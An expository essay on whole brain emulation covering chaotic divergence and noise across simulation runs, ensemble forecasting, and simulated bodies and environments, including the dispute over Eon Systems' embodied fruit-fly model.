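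Over long runs, such errors can compound. If a sideload wrongly says early in a conversation that it loves sailing, it predicts its later replies partly from that claim, and after some weeks it may say it owns a boat. Similarly, a brain model's activity may slowly settle into a state the real brain never enters. A run can differ from what the original did without drifting, because the original might have gone that way too. It has drifted if it has left the range of things the original could have done. ZAPBench's half-minute forecasts are far too short to test for this over a day or a lifetime.

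## One run or a distribution of outcomes

Anyone who wants to detect drift has to know how widely the original's behaviour could have varied. Each run follows one trajectory, which is one of many sequences of states that could have followed from the same start. The outcome distribution is the set of all possible results with their probabilities. Builders can estimate it with an ensemble, a collection of runs with varied noise, starting states or parameters, but 900 runs take 900 times as much computation as one. Whether an ensemble is worth the extra computation depends on how much the runs would differ and on what the emulation is for.

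### Chaos, noise and determinism

Nothing in Sandberg and Bostrom's state equations is random, so a model with exactly the right rule, input and starting state would match the original forever.

Chaos, which they note can appear in a system of only three neurons, makes this impossible in practice, although it involves no randomness either. In a chaotic system small errors grow, roughly exponentially, until they are as large as the system's normal variation. Suppose a starting error of one part in a million grows at a rate of 10 per second. (The rate is only an illustration.) After t seconds the error is

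10^−6 × e^(10t)

and it reaches full size, where the model's state resembles the original's no more than two unrelated moments of brain activity resemble each other, at

t = ln(10^6) / 10 ≈ 1.4 seconds

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely lets the emulation follow the original for only ln(1,000) / 10, or about 0.7, more seconds. To follow it for a minute, the builders would need a starting error smaller than 10^−260. Standard computer arithmetic rounds numbers at about the sixteenth digit, so even two computers that start from the same file but round differently would produce completely different results in under four seconds.

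Noise, by contrast, consists of random events that keep disturbing the brain as it runs. Transmitter release at a synapse depends on a small number of molecules, and a spike often arrives without releasing any transmitter. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) cite estimates that, at synapses between one type of large cortical neuron, the chance of release is about 50 percent in a slice of tissue and perhaps 10 percent in a living animal.

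Chaos and noise are hard to tell apart by watching neurons fire. The output neurons in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* follow a deterministic rule, yet their spikes look random even without external noise. In an emulation, the noise comes from a random-number generator, which repeats its sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Builders can therefore replay a run exactly on the same machine with the same input, which nobody can do with a brain.

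### The softer standard

Sandberg and Bostrom justify their softer standard by arguing that brains have meaningful states despite noise, so model errors smaller than that noise shouldn't prevent an emulation from having them.

This is convincing for errors that resemble noise and push the brain in a different direction each time, but less so for an error that always pushes the same way. If a coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, the bias is tiny compared with the randomness of any one toss. But over 10,000 tosses it adds 100 heads on average, while chance typically shifts the total by about 50. Over 40,000 tosses it adds 400, while chance shifts the total by about 100. A model whose inhibitory synapses are all 1 percent too weak could likewise pass the noise test at every step and still become steadily more excitable than its original.

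It would be better to judge an emulation's fidelity by its distribution of outcomes. A faithful emulation would do each kind of thing about as often as the original would have. This is harder to check because the original lived only once, and tests of fidelity would need a way to score a distribution.

### What one extra spike does

If small disturbances usually died out, the runs in an ensemble would be nearly identical and one would be enough. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) tested this by adding a single spike to one neuron in the part of the rat cortex that handles whisker touch. The extra spike produced about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, the fourth round would contain more than 600,000 spikes. Inhibition keeps the total from growing like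 this for long, but the pattern of which neurons fire and when can keep changing.

London and colleagues calculate that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus. For comparison, the resting voltage and firing threshold are 7 millivolts apart in the fly model of Shiu and colleagues. London and colleagues conclude that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, since exact spike times would be too unreliable. If so, an emulation may lose little by getting the timing of individual spikes wrong.

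A model allows a cleaner test, because researchers can run it twice from the same state. Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, did this with a million simulated neurons, no sensory input and no noise, adding one spike to one neuron in the second run. The two runs looked alike at first, but on average their overall electrical activity differed by one standard deviation after 400 milliseconds, and eventually the change affected every neuron. The choice of neuron made no significant difference, and removing a spike had the same effect as adding one. Adding a single synaptic input, a smaller disturbance, took longer to spread and often changed nothing.

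Izhikevich and Edelman offer two readings of this. Individual spikes may be too volatile to matter, so that only statistical patterns count, or every spike may help determine what the brain does at a particular moment. The readings are compatible. Statistical patterns can be enough for reproducing typical activity, but predicting what the brain will do at a given time may depend on individual spikes.

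In *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024) used a newer model of one hemisphere of the human cortex, with 3.5 million neurons. They found that one extra spike affected all 34 areas in under 50 milliseconds, counting an area as affected if at least one spike there appeared, disappeared or moved. They caution that such effects may be invisible in the activity of whole populations.

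Nolte and colleagues compared the effects of chaos and noise in a detailed model of 31,346 neurons from the rat cortex. They ran the model up to a chosen moment, saved its complete state, and resumed it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages were more than half as far apart as in unrelated runs. When they used the same random numbers in both runs but added one spike to one of them, the runs still separated, but more slowly. So did runs in which a tiny current had shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds. When the team replayed recorded input to each neuron separately, so that no neuron could affect another, the extra spike caused only a brief disturbance. So the model is chaotic, but random failures at synapses mostly determine how quickly its runs separate.

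Experiments on living mice give less consistent results. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* cites a study by Kwan and Dan in which stimulating one cell in the visual cortex activated only 20 of 1,152 other pyramidal cells, the main excitatory type. However, *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, a 2025 preprint by Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues, reports that when light was used to make one neuron fire several times in awake mice, about 15 percent of the recorded neurons increased their firing within 132 milliseconds. The effect faded soon after stimulation ended.

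Even so, the disturbance itself may have lasted. Ribeiro and colleagues averaged over 100 or more trials for each neuron. If the extra spikes change the network's activity differently each time, the differences cancel in the average even though every trial is permanently changed. Ruling this out would require running the same brain twice from the same state.

### How the choice of neuron model affects divergence

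The rate at which runs separate also depends on how a model neuron starts a spike. *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State* (2010) finds strong chaos in networks of theta neurons, whose voltage rises smoothly into each spike, and considers long, precisely timed sequences of spikes unlikely in the cortex. But in the integrate-and-fire networks of *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011), very small disturbances die out, while an extra spike or a change at one synapse puts the network on a different trajectory. Each trajectory is like a path down the middle of a narrow tube. The network returns to the middle after a small push, but a larger push moves it into a neighbouring tube, and neighbouring tubes separate exponentially fast. *Statistical mechanics of phase-space partitioning in large-scale spiking neuron circuits* (2017) finds that a small push fades in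 roughly the time a neuron's voltage takes to leak away, which is 10 milliseconds in that model.

The calculation with the error of 10^−6 doesn't apply to such a network. A starting error that fits inside the tube vanishes, so a good enough measurement would allow an emulation to track the network exactly. This wouldn't work for a real brain, because its synapses constantly fail at random, and a single failure can be enough to move the activity into a different tube.

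*Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf, 2024) connects the smooth and abrupt cases with a model neuron whose spikes can start more or less sharply. As the start was made sharper, the fastest error growth first increased and then fell. Beyond the peak, the network was nearly stable for long stretches, interrupted by short bursts of intense chaos when an input reached a neuron already on its way to a spike. The firing rates and the irregularity of the spikes hardly changed throughout. A builder could therefore match all the usual firing statistics of a brain and still get runs that diverge at the wrong rate. This may matter less in a noisy emulation, if synaptic failures separate the runs first.

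### When divergence reaches behaviour

Two runs can differ in every spike while the emulated person does the same thing in both. The most direct evidence on how much single neurons affect behaviour comes from rats. In *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to respond when they felt a weak current in the whisker area of the cortex. They then made a single neuron there fire a short train of spikes, which induced a response in 5 percent of trials on average, with large differences between neurons.

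Later experiments suggest that most neurons have less influence. *Behavioral detectability of single-cell stimulation in the ventral posterior medial nucleus* (Voigt, Brecht and Houweling, 2008) reports that adding about 18 spikes to single neurons in the thalamus, which relays touch to the cortex, did not make rats respond more often. *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance* (Borst and Houweling, 2018) tests whether stimulating one cortical neuron could help a rat notice a barely perceptible touch. Most excitatory neurons made no difference when stimulated, but a few very touch-sensitive ones in the deep layers helped, as did inhibitory neurons of one type. Even these effects appeared under favourable conditions, in trained animals and with stimuli at the limit of what they could detect.

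Brains can also absorb disturbances. An attractor is a state, or a repeating pattern of states, that a system returns to after a small push, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. If memories and habits work like this, many different spike patterns lead to the same recollection or action. *Noise in Neurons and Synapses Enables Reliable Associative Memory Storage* (Zhang, Zhang and Stepanyants, 2021) shows that model cortical circuits can store associations reliably even though their neurons and synapses are noisy. Linneweber and colleagues' flies kept much the same walking habits from day to day, presumably with different spikes each time.

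Strong sensory input also makes runs more alike. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings from mice feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70 percent of the spikes came within milliseconds-long windows after a touch, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is theoretically possible. When Nolte and colleagues fed their model a recorded pattern of touch signals, some neurons fired at almost the same times in every run, although the voltages kept diverging as fast as before. Most neurons became this reliable only when they also received signals from the rest of the circuit.

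This result weakens London and colleagues' case for relying on firing rates alone, at least during a stimulus. It also means that Izhikevich and Edelman's simulation of a cortex without sensory input probably exaggerates how much two runs of an emulation would differ when both are looking at the same face.

Behaviour should therefore vary little between runs when the brain is well inside one attractor, and a lot when it is close to the border between two. A man who has taken sugar in his tea for forty years will take it in practically every run. If he has spent a month unable to decide about a job in another city, he may accept it in some runs and refuse it in others. Plasticity then makes the difference permanent, because the runs store different memories, and a year later they would differ in much more than the job. Identical twins diverge in a similar way, although chance has already made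 their brains different before birth.

### Three sources of spread

To separate the reasons why runs differ, one can add two things to the roadmap's rule for the next state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t), θ, n(t))

Here n(t) is the noise at each step, and θ is the set of parameters, such as synapse strengths. An ensemble can vary the noise, the starting state x(0), or θ. Noise is part of the brain itself, so its effect would remain even if the builders knew everything about the person at the start. The variation in outcomes from x(0) and θ comes from the builders' ignorance and shrinks with better measurement.

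Builders can save one state and resume it many times with new random seeds, as Nolte and colleagues did with their model. They don't need to include every source of noise. In that model, an additional source would have made the runs diverge faster than synaptic noise already did only if it changed voltages by more than about 1 millivolt.

Giving two versions of an emulation the same random seed, for instance with and without a drug, does not guarantee that both get the same noise. Nolte and colleagues point out that in their synapse model, one extra spike uses up a random number and so changes the outcome for the next spike at that synapse. A program could keep the noise the same by tying each random number to a particular synapse and moment. Even then, chaos will soon make the two runs diverge, and after that only comparing whole ensembles of runs can show what the drug does.

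**Starting state.** A scan of preserved tissue doesn't record which neurons were about to fire. Drawing each neuron's voltage at random would mostly produce combinations that never occur in a brain. It is safer to let the emulation run until it settles, then save its state at many different moments to use as starting points. Early activity can be misleading. In some of Pronold and colleagues' simulations, activity began at a high level and only later dropped to the state that matched human data.

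Errors in the firing pattern soon stop mattering, because noise and chaos would have scrambled the pattern anyway. After about 400 milliseconds, Nolte and colleagues could no longer tell from the voltages that two runs had started from the same state. Errors in slowly changing quantities matter more. If the scan doesn't show whether the person was exhausted or had high levels of a stress hormone, the ensemble should include runs with each possibility.

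Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often don't determine a model's parameters uniquely. For example, in Pronold and colleagues' main model, the connections between areas are stronger onto inhibitory neurons than onto excitatory ones. But when they assumed different proportions of the two cell types, a model with equally strong connections onto both also matched resting brain activity well. An ensemble should include such alternatives, because models that agree at rest might respond differently to a drug or a shock.

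As with voltages, builders shouldn't draw the parameters independently. When Pronold and colleagues gave their neurons properties drawn from measured distributions, their model matched real activity less closely than when every neuron had average properties. They suggest that a real neuron's excitability may be matched to the strength of its input, so that very excitable cells don't receive strong input. A better method is to generate many complete sets of parameters, refit each to the data, and keep all those that fit about equally well.

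The forecast should show how much of the spread comes from each source. Suppose an ensemble gives a negotiator a 50 percent chance of accepting an offer. If every parameter set gives about 50 percent, the negotiator really could go either way. If half the sets give 10 percent and the other half 90, he has more or less made up his mind and the builders don't know which way. For a yes-or-no outcome the variance is p(1 − p), and it divides as follows:

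total variance = average variance within sets + variance between sets

0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16

In this second case, nearly two thirds of the variance comes from the builders' ignorance, which another experiment on his brain might remove. The builders need several runs from each parameter set to tell the two cases apart.

### Sampling runs or computing the probabilities

An ensemble estimates probabilities by counting. In principle one could compute them directly, by following the probability of every state instead of following one state at a time. If P(x) is the present probability of state x, and T(x → y) is the chance that x leads to y, then the probability of y at the next step is

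P_next(y) = Σ P(x) × T(x → y), summed over all states x

This works well when there are few states. Suppose that in each minute an undecided customer has a 10 percent chance of buying, a 20 percent chance of leaving and a 70 percent chance of remaining undecided. The probability that she eventually buys is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or one third, which can be calculated without running a simulation.

The sum is too long to compute for a brain. Even if each of the worm's 302 neurons could only be on or off, there would be 2^302, or about 10^91, possible states. But the number of runs needed for a given precision doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

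Researchers can shorten the direct calculation by following the distribution of voltages in a population of similar neurons. The usual version treats the many small inputs to a neuron as smooth random noise. Engelken and colleagues show that this fails when spikes start very abruptly, because a neuron then receives too few inputs during the critical moment for them to blend into smooth noise. More importantly for emulation, treating neurons as interchangeable discards whatever distinguishes one person's synapses from another's.

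If builders trained a distilled emulation on an ensemble of runs, it could output probabilities directly and answer many similar questions with little computation.

### Why the average run can be impossible

The average of hundreds of runs is often not a possible course of events, let alone the most likely one. If a man steps left around a puddle in half the runs and right in the other half, his average path runs through the middle of it.

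Averaging runs can also mislead about activity inside the brain. *A new description of epileptic seizures based on dynamic analysis* presents a model of the cortex and thalamus that, at some settings, either comes to rest or goes into large oscillations, depending on where it starts. If half the runs oscillate in step, averaging them with the resting runs gives an oscillation of half the size, which the model would not sustain. If the oscillations are out of step, they cancel, and the average looks calm although half the runs show a seizure. Similarly, when a neuron fires once in every run but at slightly different times, the average is a low, smooth hump that contains no spike.

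Averaging parameters can also fail. Suppose a circuit works only when the product of two synaptic strengths is 1. Strengths of 4 and 0.25 work, and so do 0.25 and 4, but averaging the two sets gives 2.125 and 2.125, whose product is about 4.5. This is another reason to keep each well-fitting parameter set as a separate member of the ensemble.

Builders can average the runs to answer a question about a quantity, such as how many hours a patient is likely to sleep. To answer a question about what will happen, they should sort the runs into kinds of outcome, report how often each kind occurs, and show an actual run as an example of each.

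### How many runs are enough

To estimate a probability p to within a margin d, with 95 percent confidence, one needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent runs. For a probability of 30 percent and a margin of 3 percentage points:

n = 3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.03² ≈ 900

Halving the margin would take four times as many. The runs needed merely to notice a rare outcome follow from the chance of missing it every time. An outcome with a 1 percent probability fails to appear in n runs with probability 0.99^n, and this falls to 5 percent at

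n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 300

An outcome with a 1 percent probability has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 300 runs, but 300 runs are too few to estimate that probability well. Estimating it to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 4,200 runs.

The Fudan University model takes 120 hours to simulate one hour, so 900 one-hour runs would occupy its 14,000 graphics processors for more than twelve years. Ensembles of human emulations will therefore need much faster machines. If the emulations have experiences, each run may also matter morally.

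The formulas assume independent runs, but runs that share a parameter set are not independent. For the negotiator whose parameter sets are split between 10 and 90 percent, running 30 sets 30 times each gives a margin of about 14 points on the overall probability. Running 900 sets once each reduces the margin to about 3 points, but the builders can't tell how much of the spread comes from their own ignorance of the right parameters. A sensible compromise is to run many sets once and repeat some of them. More runs won't correct a mistake that all the parameter sets share.

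### When one run is enough

One run is enough for someone who wants to continue living as an emulation, as long as it is drawn fairly from what the person could have done. A biological life also follows only one of the courses it could have taken, and no other run would be more truly that person's future.

Builders shouldn't turn off the noise to make the emulation predictable, because a noiseless run may do something the original brain could never have done. When Izhikevich and Edelman started their model without random releases of transmitter, its activity died out within seconds. The activity could sustain itself without them only after half an hour of simulated noise, during which plasticity had adjusted the synapses.

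Builders can also introduce bias by choosing which run to keep. If they simulate a patient's first day ten times and keep the run in which she takes the news most calmly, she begins her new life with a reaction she might have had only one time in ten. If they did this every day, she would gradually become so calm that her friends would find it odd.

A builder who only wants a capable mind can also use a single run, but will need many runs to find out how often that mind makes a serious mistake.

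In forecasting, one run is misleading. If a patient has a 30 percent chance of relapsing on a new drug, a single run will show no relapse seven times out of ten, and three runs will all show no relapse about a third of the time. Because a run is so detailed, a doctor who watches an emulated patient recover and return to work may forget that this was only one possible outcome.

The problem is worse when the aim is to reconstruct someone who died without a scan, because letters, like the diary, are consistent with many possible brains. Builders could include many of these candidates in the ensemble. If they ask why a woman left her husband, for example, they could treat an answer as supported only if most of the candidates give it.

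The builders could also discard runs that contradict known facts about her life. If she made ten recorded decisions, each between two equally likely options, only about one run in 1,024 will match them all. It takes less computation to stop at each decision, drop the runs that don't match, and continue several copies of each remaining run with fresh noise. But after many decisions, all the surviving runs may descend from a few early ones and agree about her childhood for that reason alone. Candidates may also agree because the builders filled the gaps in all of them from the same average brain, so the builders should vary those guesses too before treating agreement as evidence about her.

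## Building the body and the surroundings

Builders have to give an emulated brain a body and surroundings. Without input or a way to act, it would be of little use to a forecaster, and nobody would choose to continue life as one. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute divides the work among three connected programs. A brain emulator simulates the neurons. A body simulator converts motor nerve signals into movement and light, sound and contact into sensory nerve signals, and it tracks bodily states that affect the brain. An environment simulator computes the surroundings.

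### Once round the loop

Suppose an emulated woman picks up a cup of tea. Neurons in the brain emulator fire, and the body simulator converts their signals into muscle forces that move her arm. These forces also depend on each muscle's current length and how fast that length is changing. The environment simulator uses a physics engine, a program that computes how objects move and collide, to work out where her fingers touch the cup and how hard they press. The body simulator then turns the pressure on her skin, the warmth of the cup and the stretch in her muscles into spikes for the brain emulator. If the cup starts to slip, those spikes change and she grips harder, which changes the pressure that the environment simulator computes next.

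This is a closed loop, because her actions change her surroundings, which change what she senses. Even simple movements depend on such feedback. Without any, an animal would take the same step on ice as on sand. Sandberg and Bostrom describe Örjan Ekeberg's models of a lamprey swimming, a stick insect walking and the hind legs of a cat, in which stretch receptors let the movement adapt to outside forces.

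It isn't obvious where the brain emulator should stop and the body simulator begin. If the scan ends at the neck, the body simulator has to reproduce the functions of the spinal cord. In flies, a map published in 2026 traces how the central nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map shows local circuits that together coordinate behaviour, and challenges the idea that control is centralized. A body simulator with only muscles and joints would leave such circuits out.

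### Adequate and convincing simulations

Sandberg and Bostrom call a simulated body "adequate" if it gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act, and "convincing" if it feels nearly or exactly like the original. Likewise, adequate surroundings activate the brain and let it interact enough for builders to evaluate it, while convincing surroundings are hard or impossible for the emulated being to tell from reality.

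For a worm, simplified water and a chemical trail to follow may be enough. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) says that game engines and virtual worlds such as *Second Life* could probably already provide adequate surroundings, although these offered only sight and sound. It suggests that convincing surroundings might be necessary only for the long-term mental well-being of emulated people or other mammals, and it goes through what each sense would need.

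| Sense | What the simulators compute | Cost or main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | The light reaching the eyes, about 30 times per second | 520 to 1,040 trillion operations per second |
| Hearing | Sound waves in air, and the vibrations of colliding objects | Up to 16 trillion operations per second for a room measuring 2 × 2 × 2 metres |
| Smell | The spread of chemicals through air | Deciding which molecules to include |
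| Taste | Contact with a handful of receptor types | The texture and smell of food in the mouth |
| Touch | Forces and vibrations on the skin | Perhaps 1,000 or more updates per second |
| Limb position | The stretch of muscles and tendons | The body simulator already has this information |
| Balance | Fluid movement in the inner ear, and gravity | Almost no computation |

The estimate for vision may be too high because it assumes a complete, sharp picture, but the eye needs full detail only at the centre of its gaze. The estimate for hearing grows with the volume of air. A living room of 50 cubic metres has about six times the volume of the room in the table, so simulating its sound would take 100 trillion operations per second. Tracing the paths of sounds instead of computing the motion of all the air would probably take much less computation.

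Smell may need little computing power, because people can't tell precisely where or when a smell occurs. But builders have to decide which molecules a simulated kitchen gives off, and people have about 350 working genes for smell receptors. Eating is harder to simulate, since a convincing strawberry requires a detailed model of how the fruit changes as it is chewed. Builders can make pain less realistic. For example, the simulator could activate pain receptors when an emulated person picks up a scalding cup, so that she lets go, without making her hand throb for days afterward.

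Convincing surroundings don't have to be accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people accept a 20 percent change in an object's length when they aren't paying attention to it, but only 3 percent when they are.

They estimate that convincing surroundings would take several hundred trillion operations per second, which they call a minuscule fraction of what the brain needs. That is right for a detailed emulation, but 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons need only about 430 trillion operations per second, not counting synapses. A builder who chose these simplest neurons might therefore need as much computation for the surroundings as for the neurons.

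A human body also seems practical to simulate. One model with 200 rigid bones ran on an ordinary workstation, but soft tissue takes more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolate from a simulation of 30 arm muscles and estimate that simulating all of the body's roughly 600 muscles would take on the order of a hundred trillion operations per second.

Controlling the body is a separate problem. One walking model has 54 muscles but no nervous system, because its makers used it to find the gait that takes the least energy. An emulated person would have to control the muscles with their own brain. They may need practice to use an unfamiliar body, just as they may with a generic spinal cord.

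### Embodied worms and fish

Several groups have given simulated nervous systems simulated animal bodies. These models mix measured parts with parts the builders fitted or invented, and the proportions vary a lot.

OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, simulates the worm *C. elegans*. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm can move but can't sense what it runs into. Recordings exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the developers had to infer the properties of others from related channels in other species.

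BAAIWorm, introduced in 2024, links a simulated nervous system, body and environment so that what the worm senses affects how it moves, and its movement changes what it senses next. The worm zigzags through simulated water towards an attractive chemical. Its body has 96 muscles and a shape based on detailed anatomical data. Its nervous system has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The researchers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and set the parameters of the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions.

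In BAAIWorm, the researchers set the properties of the synapses by optimization rather than measurement. They chose values that made the network's activity resemble recordings from real worms, without strictly requiring each synapse to match its known transmitter. The model's correlations between neurons are close to the recorded ones, but this is probably better evidence that the fitting worked than that the synapses are right. Removing the connections or the neurons' branches disrupted the network's activity and made the simulated worm move forward less well. So the wiring matters in the model, though a real worm might depend on it differently. BAAIWorm also includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, which leaves it well short of a whole brain by either of the thresholds that Zanichelli and colleagues have used.

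Researchers have tested simZFish, a model of the larval zebrafish, in real water. It reproduces a small part of the fish's behaviour, the reflex of swimming to hold position when everything it sees appears to drift. The network is based on recordings of 3,070 neurons in 12 fish and on the behaviour of 38 fish. Each unit represents the average activity of many similar neurons, so the model doesn't simulate individual cells. The simulated body has seven segments and two cameras for eyes. When the researchers built a robot with the same controller, it held its position in moving water by sight alone. This is a stronger result than success in simulated water, which could depend on errors in the simulation.

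### Fly bodies

Good simulated fly bodies exist, but their builders had to supply much of the control. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) imaged an adult female fly's body in pieces, identified 67 parts and weighed them. They connected the parts at 66 joints, which can move in 102 independent ways.

Other features are approximations. The team assumed that each part has the same density throughout, and moved the joints directly instead of simulating muscles. They also used simplified formulas for the air's forces on the wings, and adjusted the coefficients until the fly could hover. Its flight remained stable when they varied the coefficients by 20 percent, so the result doesn't depend on exact values.

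The team trained artificial neural networks to control the fly's movements. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The reward was for matching films of real flies, which included about 64 minutes of walking and 43 seconds of flight. The flight films show *Drosophila hydei*, a larger species than the one whose body the team modelled. A command only has to specify how the body's position and direction should change, and the networks control the individual legs or wings to produce that change. Vaxenburg and colleagues say the networks play a role similar to that of the fly's nerve cord but aren't meant as exact models of it. They also warn against interpreting most of the control signals as biological.

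Even this simplified body runs slowly. On a single processor core, simulating 10 milliseconds of flight took about 420 milliseconds, and simulating 10 milliseconds of walking took about 70. The physics accounted for only 56 milliseconds of the flight time and 23 of the walking time.

The best-known embodied fly uses a body called NeuroMechFly, which another team built from an X-ray scan. Its first version could walk and groom. The 2024 version can also see, smell, and follow a scent while steering around obstacles.

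### The claim to have uploaded a fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself and eats. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* notes that the video also shows a cloud of moving dots in the shape of a fly's brain, captioned "simultaneous brain emulation." The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the emulation covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In a statement quoted by Futurism, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said it had closed the loop from perception to action "for the first time in a whole-brain emulation."

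Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which followed the video, is much more modest. The company had connected NeuroMechFly to the unembodied brain model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, and to another group's model of the fly's visual system. The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds, in four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world activates the corresponding sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
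2. The brain model computes how the activity spreads.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering. Another, oDN1, sets the forward speed, and the motor neuron MN9 controls feeding.
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord and work in groups. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each selected neuron affects movement. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then produce the steps. The company calls the visual activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it currently has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

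Eon concedes that an exchange every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. Vaxenburg and colleagues' simulated fly beats its wings about 200 times per second, so a flying version would complete about three wingbeats between exchanges.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body that can already walk and groom can hide a brain model's mistakes. If the brain model produces a badly timed signal, the body's controllers still turn it into a normal step, and a viewer credits the brain model. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, adds that the surroundings may be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment. A fly that meets dust, then a trail to follow, then food may never have to choose between actions.

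A team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington showed how misleading a working body can be by connecting a simulated worm nervous system to a fly's body. They used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the fly body of Vaxenburg and colleagues, thinks any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might make it walk too. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests testing a randomly wired connectome in the same body. Shiu, who is now head of engineering at Eon, agrees that the model is not a full copy of a fly and would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

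The Transmitter says Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the pieces. Eon says it chose the links between brain and body by hand and used slightly modified versions of existing walking controllers. If Eon is right, its fly has no equivalent of the trained translator in Brunton's experiment, so that experiment applies to it less directly. Even then, the walking comes from the controllers, so it is not evidence that the brain model is right.

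The critics' case is weaker about when the fly feeds or grooms, because the brain model does connect particular sensations to particular actions. Shiu and colleagues had found that shuffling the model's connection strengths nearly always abolished its response to sugar. They tested the model without a body, so the video adds little to this finding. A more informative demonstration would give the fly dust and sugar at the same time, so that it had to choose between grooming and eating, and then repeat the test with shuffled wiring. If both versions behaved equally well, the fly's success would be due to its body and surroundings.

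### What poor surroundings do

Inadequate surroundings can also make an accurate emulation seem faulty. In experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, volunteers who spent days with almost nothing to see, hear or touch found it hard to concentrate, and some hallucinated. An accurate emulation of an adult in an empty virtual room should react similarly. If it became confused, its builders might look for an error in the synapses even though the empty room had caused the confusion.

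Sandberg and Bostrom think that a person might adapt to merely adequate surroundings, but would probably find them confining or lacking in stimulation. That is reason enough for someone who hopes to live as an emulation to want something better. Poor surroundings could also make a forecast wrong, because a patient whose emulation relapses in a silent grey room might stay well at home.

An adult who enters such a room can already see, speak and recognize faces. An infant's brain is still developing some of these abilities and needs suitable input to do so. A kitten that has one eye kept closed for its first months will see poorly with that eye after it opens, even though the eye itself is healthy. Signals from the two eyes compete for cells in the visual cortex, and the open eye takes over most of them. Closing an adult cat's eye for the same length of time does little lasting harm.

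Care matters in a similar way. In Romania, researchers randomly assigned young children living in institutions to foster families or to continued institutional care. The fostered children later did better on intelligence tests, on average. Because the assignment was random, the difference is unlikely to come from foster families picking the most promising children.

An emulation that begins at or before birth therefore depends on its surroundings for its abilities as well as its comfort. Not every ability is at risk, since monkeys raised without seeing faces still prefer them at first sight. But an emulated infant who never hears language will not learn to speak, however accurate the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom consider surroundings adequate if they provide enough input for builders to activate and evaluate the brain, but an emulated infant also needs surroundings that can teach it.

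Some shortcuts that would be harmless for an adult might harm a child. An adult who overlooks a 20 percent change in an object's length already knows that objects don't stretch. A child who grew up with such changes might learn to judge size differently and misjudge distances after moving to a robot body. If the designers left out smell, an adult would miss it, but a child might never learn to tell smells apart.

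The people who care for a child are the most important part of its surroundings and the hardest to simulate. A child learns to talk from people who notice what it is looking at and answer its attempts at words, which a game character with scripted lines can't do. A simulated carer who could do this would need many of the abilities that the builders hope the child will acquire, so the builders would probably need living carers or emulations of adults. Protecting the child's welfare includes deciding what these carers would owe it.

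Poor surroundings also make mistakes harder to trace. If an emulated four-year-old doesn't talk, the cause could be a wrong rule for how synapses grow or a lack of conversation. Builders could partly separate these causes by emulating animals before attempting a human infant. An accurate emulation of a kitten should develop normal vision in normal surroundings and poor vision in one eye if that eye receives no input. If the emulation saw well in both cases, it would be less sensitive to experience than a real kitten, so its growth rule would be wrong.

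### What a simulated womb has to supply

Builders who start from an embryo also need to simulate the womb. This is in some ways easier than simulating a nursery, because a womb is dark or nearly so, its temperature hardly changes, and the fetus touches little apart from its own body, the umbilical cord and the walls. But the simulation still has to include the sounds and flavours from which a fetus learns.

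The chemical supply is much harder to get right. The simulator also needs a placenta that removes waste, and it must reproduce the mother's daily rhythm unless builders can show that the brain develops normally without it.

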